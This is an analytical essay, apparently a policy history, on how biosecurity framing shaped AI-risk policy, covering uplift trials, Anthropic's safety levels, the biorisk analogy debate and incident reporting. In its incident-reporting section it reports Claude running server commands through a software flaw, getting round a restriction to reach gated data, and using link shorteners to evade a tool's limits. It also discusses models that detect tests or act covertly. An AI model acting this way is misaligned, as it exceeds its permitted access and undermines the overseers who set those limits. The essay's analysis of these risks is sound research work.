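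Anthropic is more pessimistic about its own models. In 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation, partly because novices in its trials had planned better with the model's help. In June 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people make known weapons but not new ones, and said the judgement about new weapons was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic wrote that the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but fell short of replacing the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users.

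These are a developer's judgements about its own models. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 decision, asked Anthropic for new tests of expert-level ability, larger trials with human participants and independent risk assessments. As far as its reviewers knew, Anthropic had not added an automated expert-level test since May 2026.

By late 2026, models helped novices a great deal with written and computer-based biology tasks. For hands-on work, the best trial found at most a modest benefit, but it tested models that are now well over a year out of date, and current ones probably help more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Most trials studied novices, so they may have missed the largest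 effect.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped five attempts between December 2025 and August 2026 to use its models for work that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. It was more worried that researchers linked to hostile states routinely got around its access controls.

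### Health-security groups take up AI

Health-security organisations moved into AI quickly. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, published in *Nature*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) set out how to make AI safer. The five authors came from CHS and RAND, and included CHS's director, Thomas Inglesby. Jaspreet Pannu was a former Technology Policy Fellow, and Open Philanthropy was still funding CHS at the time.

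The Nuclear Threat Initiative, whose biosecurity programme Open Philanthropy had supported since 2017, worked more internationally. It convened scientists, companies and officials in the AIxBio Global Forum and helped found a separate organisation that develops standards and tools for DNA screening.

RAND played the largest role and had the closest ties to the earlier AI grants. Its president, Jason Matheny, was CSET's founding director and had worked at CHS. Jeff Alstott, who had circulated the licensing proposal in Congress, oversaw the programme that produced the red-team study. Open Philanthropy had given RAND grants for both AI and biosecurity, but the study's funding statement lists only gifts from RAND's supporters and income from operations, so readers can't tell whether Open Philanthropy's money paid for the study.

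RAND resembles the health-security model more closely than CSET does. It was a long-established organisation that officials respected, most of its work had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and Open Philanthropy paid it to do more on that subject. But these grants were for particular subjects, whereas CHS's money was mostly unrestricted, and no known document connects the two designs. In the work on AI and biology, health-security experts and AI policy researchers wrote together about one threat. That is stronger evidence of contact between the fields than a job Matheny held, though it is little evidence of how anyone decided to structure a grant.

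RAND's researchers have since moved away from the reassuring finding of January 2024. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, citing among other examples a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work and built a bomb. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, made a similar argument from their experience at SecureBio, saying that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Arguments from cases and experience can't establish how much a model adds, but these cast doubt on the assumption that inexperience will reliably stop an attacker.

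### What reached US policy

Two of the MIT group's proposals, model evaluation and DNA screening, appeared in Biden's executive order within five months. The order required tests of advanced models and directed officials to write a screening framework for made-to-order DNA and apply it to federally funded researchers. Little of the credit belongs to the MIT exercise, because many people had asked for both measures and biosecurity experts had wanted DNA screening since long before chatbots.

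Neither measure became a lasting federal requirement. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the screening framework. Panjabi (2026) wrote in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not advanced since January 2026. Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic had blocked its five suspicious users voluntarily, and that no law prevented such use.

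Model evaluation continued as a voluntary practice. The Commerce Department has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AI companies can choose whether to consult federal officials about risks. Inglesby wants something firmer, and told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks. In October 2026 Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which covers biosecurity among other risks. It calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objected that it is voluntary and largely lets companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

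The most complete plan comes from RAND, which proposed nine measures in August 2026, according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026). They would limit access to dangerous information, make the necessary materials harder to get, detect misuse early and deter attackers. Some would apply to specialised biological software and data as well as to chatbots. The plan's lead author, Steph Guerra, suggested tiers of access, so that only legitimate scientists could use the most dangerous data. She said most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. In *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), she argued for building these layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-assisted bioweapon.

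RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent. This extends the shared-systems argument, since an attacker who expects a quick response may decide not to attack. Preparedness could deter a government or a group with political aims, which would lose much and gain little from a failed attack. It is less likely to deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't mind a high chance of failure.

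Security specialists now largely accept the basic concern. In a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, 70% thought that AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would be within two to three years. Their top worry was a pandemic. This is a big change from 2017, when Claire Zabel described the field's near-taboo on such subjects.

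### Room for other AI risks

The success of biological attack as a case for AI policy might help other AI concerns by creating institutions that can also deal with them, or it might use up the attention they need. There is some evidence for both.

Testing arrangements have spread beyond biology, and companies that set danger thresholds for biological weapons also set them for other abilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which raises concerns about both misuse and autonomy. Berger and Oehlsen list both biological misuse and loss of control among the risks that most concern Open Philanthropy, and they support testing models for deception and sabotage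 as well as biological knowledge. An organisation that can test a model for one danger already has the staff and access to test it for others.

In September 2026, insiders at Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone. Bettelheim and Owens reported that the warnings were refocusing attention on biology. Most of their article is about dangerous research, DNA and viruses, and they quote a concern about AI agents acting on their own only near the end. A warning about AI in general became a story about biological weapons, presumably because those were easier to explain and had known remedies.

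Some of the remedies for biological misuse also don't address loss of control. An uplift trial measures what people can do with a model's help, so a model could pass and still be prone to deceive its developers or resist correction. DNA screening might obstruct an AI system that tried to order a pathogen for itself, but it wouldn't stop one from copying itself to other computers. Officials could adopt every biological safeguard on RAND's list and reasonably feel that they had dealt with AI risk, even though most of the loss-of-control problem would remain.

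The crowding out is probably limited so far. Biology brought AI companies and national security officials into regular contact over model testing, and in 2023 loss of control had little prospect of doing that alone. The October 2026 accord even has superintelligence in its name. But proposals for detailed action still tend to start from biology. Panjabi, who wants the government to agree in advance on warning signs and responses, proposed three triggers that week: evidence that a person without advanced training has used AI to solve problems that used to require an expert, an order for a dangerous AI-generated DNA sequence, and proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. Only the DNA order might reveal a model acting on its own, and only if the model had turned to biology.

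## How far biological risk and AI risk call for the same approach

In a 2017 talk on biosecurity, Claire Zabel compared the field with AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Her audience of effective altruists knew AI better than biology, so she concentrated on the differences. She said that more of the danger in biology comes from people who want to do harm, while more of the danger in AI comes from well-meaning developers and curious researchers. She could also imagine millions of people eventually being able to cause a destructive outbreak, whereas a few laboratories held most AI capability.

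She also saw less to gain in biosecurity, where the best result is that nothing happens, than in AI, which could greatly improve human life if it goes well. Companies can develop vaccines and masks without the cooperation of whoever releases a virus, but the laboratories that create the danger from AI also have to do much of the work of reducing it.

If she was right, a funder needs a different strategy in each field. A biosecurity think tank can do most of its good by advising the defenders, mainly governments and their health departments, but an AI think tank also has to influence a few developers, directly or through the government.

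### How the contrast has aged

Biological attacks remain very rare. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. One release of a contagious engineered pathogen could still cause a catastrophe, but Zabel's emphasis on malice depended on what attackers might do in future. AI has also raised worries about malicious users. When someone uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack, the danger comes from human intent, as it does in the rest of biosecurity. Zabel's contrast between biological risk and AI risk now applies mainly to loss of control of AI.

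More organisations can build advanced AI than in 2017, though nowhere near millions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) refers to "a sizable number of actors" with that ability.

The difference in benefits is smaller than it looks, because Zabel compared biosecurity, a protective activity, with AI, a technology. Biotechnology also has large benefits, as she said of gene editing, and she described regulators trying to restrict risky research without holding back useful work. AI regulators have the same problem. But a single dangerous project in biology is easier to give up than AI development. Scientists could oppose building mirror bacteria without opposing biotechnology, whereas Amodei considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because the world would lose its benefits.

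The point about separate defences has held up best. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* stresses that the biological risk from AI depends on the user's skill, intent and access to laboratories and materials, as well as on the model. A government can act on several of these factors without changing the model. It has fewer such options against loss of control. Outsiders can repair software that a rogue system might exploit, but only the developer can change how it trains a model or monitor what the model does inside the company. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against badly built AI. If he is right, much of the defence would come from the same companies as the danger.

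### The dispute over the analogy

David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, drew a broader conclusion in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that was online by November 2024. He argues that the differences between the two risks are "much more compelling" than the similarities.

He first compared what each danger can attack. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and are studied on an enormous scale. AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, economies, courts and politics, few of which were designed to withstand such an attack.

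Biology also has more established protections than AI. States have banned biological weapons, and laboratories have spent decades reducing accidents. Doctors and governments know which diseases to report and to whom. Researchers have a personal reason to follow safety rules, because carelessness could infect them. When Manheim wrote, AI had no agreed list of incidents to report, no body to receive the reports and no required standards for developing risky systems.

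His comparison of spending is misleading, however, because nearly all health spending pays for ordinary care. He compared tens of trillions of dollars a year for global health with, at best, a few tens of millions for managing AI risk, a ratio of about a million to one. Gregory Lewis's guide for 80,000 Hours put spending on catastrophic biological risk at about $1 billion a year, after adjusting for relevance, and spending on AI safety at tens of millions, a ratio of between ten and a hundred to one.

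The post also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where readers raised several objections. One commenter doubted that immunology was well understood. The commenter said an immunologist who was asked whether a new vaccine would trigger an autoimmune reaction would recommend laboratory tests and then trials, because no theory could settle the question. Manheim replied that this was the difference he had in mind. He said biologists have expensive but trusted methods for getting an answer, while AI developers can't verify that a system is safe without deploying it, and even deployment reveals little about later misuse.

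A commenter called Steve had a deeper objection, that an analogy can be judged only for a particular point, not by adding up similarities and differences. He and David Manheim, for example, are much alike in how their blood circulates but perhaps very different when it comes to films. Steve feared that people would cite Manheim's post to dismiss sound comparisons. For instance, someone might observe that governments had underinvested in pandemic defences even after COVID-19, and conclude that a first AI disaster might not prompt enough action either. The differences Manheim lists don't affect that argument.

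Manheim answered that careful reasoners could separate the similarities from the differences, but that in practice people were not doing so. He accepted specific comparisons, such as the need to act early against something that grows exponentially, but objected to general ones, such as the claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens. By the end their views were close. Steve had the better principle, though Manheim's concern about loose comparisons was reasonable. Matthew Barnett's *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024) collects examples that include an engineered virus, a corporation and the summoning of a demon. A person who starts from the virus will probably think of containment, while one who starts from the corporation will think of company law.

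Some of the differences Manheim described have narrowed since he wrote. Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risk in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and these helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. California now requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. AI therefore has some standards and somewhere to send reports, although the rules are new and cover only some places. The range of possible targets is still wide, and there is still no treaty comparable to the ban on biological weapons. Personal incentives also still differ, because an AI researcher who skips a safety test is in no special danger.

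### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

The first company framework, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels modelled "loosely" on the biosafety levels that US agencies set for laboratories. In both schemes, each level covers greater danger and adds precautions to those of the level below.

| Level | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels, 2023 |
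|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill. Basic laboratory hygiene | Models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. No special measures |
| 2 | Microbes of moderate hazard, such as *Staphylococcus aureus*. Restricted access, and cabinets for work that creates sprays | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful. Basic security, misuse filters and tests for warning signs |
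| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis. Controlled airflow | Substantially greater risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomy. Strong security, and expert attempts to defeat the safeguards before release |
| 4 | Often fatal microbes that usually lack a vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus. Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets | Left for later |

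Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of such a catastrophe above what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it completed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was at level 2.

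A microbe's biosafety level depends partly on whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease it causes. Similarly, an AI model could drop from level 3 to level 2 if society's biological or computer defences improved. Both schemes exist to let risky work continue under precautions.

The main difference is what people know beforehand. A laboratory assesses a microbe's hazard before work begins, using past infections and earlier research, whereas a developer finds out what an AI model can do by testing it during and after training. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in 2023, writing that its higher safety levels described systems nobody had built, while the top biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist. The closest match in biology is gain-of-function research, where scientists alter a virus without knowing exactly how dangerous the result will be.

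The hazard is also harder to measure for AI. In a history of the policy's revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that some early tests omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. By February 2026 the company was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models could automate AI research, and its assessments were more subjective than it wanted.

Biosafety levels also cover only containment. A laboratory that studies Marburg virus doesn't sell access to it, but an AI company makes its money by letting the public use its models. Anthropic therefore needed separate rules for deployment, and the biosafety levels offered little guidance on these. The company both wrote the rules and decided whether it had met them.

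Anthropic later abandoned most of its system of safety levels. In October 2024 it stopped assigning levels to models and used them only for sets of safeguards. Early autonomous abilities now led to more testing instead of moving a model to level 3. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, saying that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

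The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the levels as names for protections already in place. For future models, Anthropic found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low once a model crosses one of four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
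- replacing the rare experts needed to make new ones
- being in a position to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely
- automating or greatly speeding up research, starting with AI research

A biosafety manual can list airlocks and suits because people have worked with similar microbes for decades. Anthropic gave up its equivalent list of AI safeguards because it couldn't predict far enough ahead which ones would work.

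Anthropic also changed what it promises to do when precautions fall behind. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic firmly promises to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and when all its main competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. A laboratory working with Marburg virus has to keep its suits and airlocks whatever other laboratories do. Anthropic argues that if a careful AI developer stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. GovAI thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to leave in place promises it wouldn't keep, but said the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the new policy and how other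 companies reacted.

Anthropic can still stop voluntarily. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. But Anthropic can reverse such a decision whenever it likes, so the pause is weaker than the rule it had in 2023.

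The safety levels are a documented case of borrowing from biology, but the source was laboratory safety rather than the health-security organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Anthropic credited the broader idea of a responsible scaling policy to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models.

### Incident reports and disease surveillance

Open Philanthropy used the shared-systems argument to justify most of CHS's general work, but made no such argument for CSET. Looking at incident reporting is one way to see whether a similar argument could be made for AI.

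In disease surveillance, doctors report unusual illnesses to an agency, which compares reports from many places. The agency can therefore detect an outbreak whether its cause is natural or engineered.

An AI equivalent would collect ordinary failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. The company briefed the White House, notified each agency and reported minimal real-world effects.

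These were small failures, much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents the company had reported in July and September. But a model that escaped human control would also get around restrictions. If such incidents became more frequent or more elaborate from one model to the next, the trend would appear in the reports. A system for recording ordinary failures could therefore give early warning of a larger problem, much as a disease surveillance network does.

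Reports from real use are particularly valuable because they can reveal problems that tests miss by covering too few cases. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 tasks and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of that result would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so the testers can be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. But if users give the model a million similar tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would still produce almost 3,000 failures a day.

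This reasoning assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that people notice when it misbehaves. Neither assumption is safe when the risk is loss of control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, may be better at acting covertly, and may change suddenly as they grow. It judges that the company is "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that is known or appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so when misalignment is pervasive and unknown, where ordinary observation helps least.

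The same report uses experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. This is a form of the shared-systems argument, because it treats observations from everyday use as evidence about a catastrophe. Such evidence is reasonable if problems grow gradually, but weak if a new model is much better than its predecessors at hiding them.

Disease surveillance can also miss infections that spread silently for years, which the sewage sequencing in Open Philanthropy's newer biosecurity plan is meant to detect. Monitoring a model's internal activity could serve a similar purpose in AI, but a model, unlike a virus, may be able to detect the monitoring and change its behaviour.

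Tests for different dangers can share staff and access to models, but they produce different evidence. For weapons, Anthropic asks developers to show that neither users nor people who steal a model can get dangerous help from it. For sabotage, it asks them to show that the model itself won't act against people, perhaps by limiting its access, monitoring its work and looking for signs of deception. Ordinary ability tests help with both while models are too weak to carry out long plans, including secret ones. Once models are capable enough, developers also need evidence about how the models tend to behave.

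A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Like governments facing an outbreak, AI companies may be tempted to say nothing, because a report could damage their reputation or sales. One remedy is to give outside evaluators employee-like access inside the companies, as Amodei recommended and Anthropic has begun to do. A developer that receives a warning has an advantage over a health department because it can withdraw a faulty model from all its customers at once. It loses that advantage if someone steals the model or if the developer has published it for anyone to download.

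A version of the shared-systems argument works for AI, but it covers fewer risks than it does for disease. Incident reporting can catch visible failures that grow over time, and the organisations that run it would be useful in an emergency. It can't be the main protection against a model that hides what it is doing. Even for visible failures, the right kind of system may be far too small, as contact tracing was in the United States.

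### How each frame shifts priorities

Both health security and national security can draw people away from catastrophic risk, but in different directions. In health security, common outbreaks get most of the attention, so catastrophic risks are neglected. Money that could have gone to respirators or limits on mirror bacteria goes to general preparedness, which still does some good.

An AI agency built on the health-security pattern might come to focus on minor failures in the same way. Most of the reports it received would concern such failures, and it could show Congress how many it had resolved. It would have more trouble showing that it had prevented a loss of control.

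People working in national security are tempted to concentrate on rivals. Richard Danzig argued in *Technology Roulette* that pursuing technological superiority could itself raise the risk of losing control. This is worse than neglect, since misdirected effort may add to the danger. AI companies' current policies show the same pressure. Amodei wants developers to slow down, but also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He acknowledges that a company with a lead has more influence over safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. If every careful company reasons this way, each has a motive to stay ahead.

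Health security has this problem too. Gain-of-function research meant to prepare for natural viruses can create dangerous new ones, and if the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the attacker worked in a biodefence programme. Even so, most health-security work is much less likely to backfire. A country that improves its disease surveillance doesn't threaten its neighbours, and usually helps them.

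The counter-argument is that security agencies have their own safety traditions, some stricter than anything in public health. American nuclear weapons have coded locks, and no one may handle them alone. Engineers design them so that an accidental explosion at one point in the weapon should not set off a nuclear one. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line for emergencies. People who have managed such weapons may take accidents more seriously than a software company does.

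Some of this is already being applied to AI. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is close to what Danzig recommended in 2018. Anthropic now recommends security for its more dangerous thresholds that is roughly equal to the fourth level on a RAND scale. The scale ranks protections by how capable an attacker they can stop. As the company moved away from biosafety levels, it adopted this scale from security research for one part of the problem.

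Nuclear safety depends on custody, though, which limits what it can offer AI policy. A government owns the weapons, knows where they are and can keep almost everyone away from them. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months. Methods for guarding a weapon can help a company protect a model from theft, but they are less useful for a product that the public uses every day.

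The traditions also developed alongside the arms race and did not always restrain it. During the 1960s the US Air Force kept bombers in the air with live hydrogen bombs, ready to retaliate against a Soviet attack. In 1966 one of them collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain and scattered plutonium near a village. The flights continued until 1968, when another bomber crashed in Greenland and contaminated the ice.
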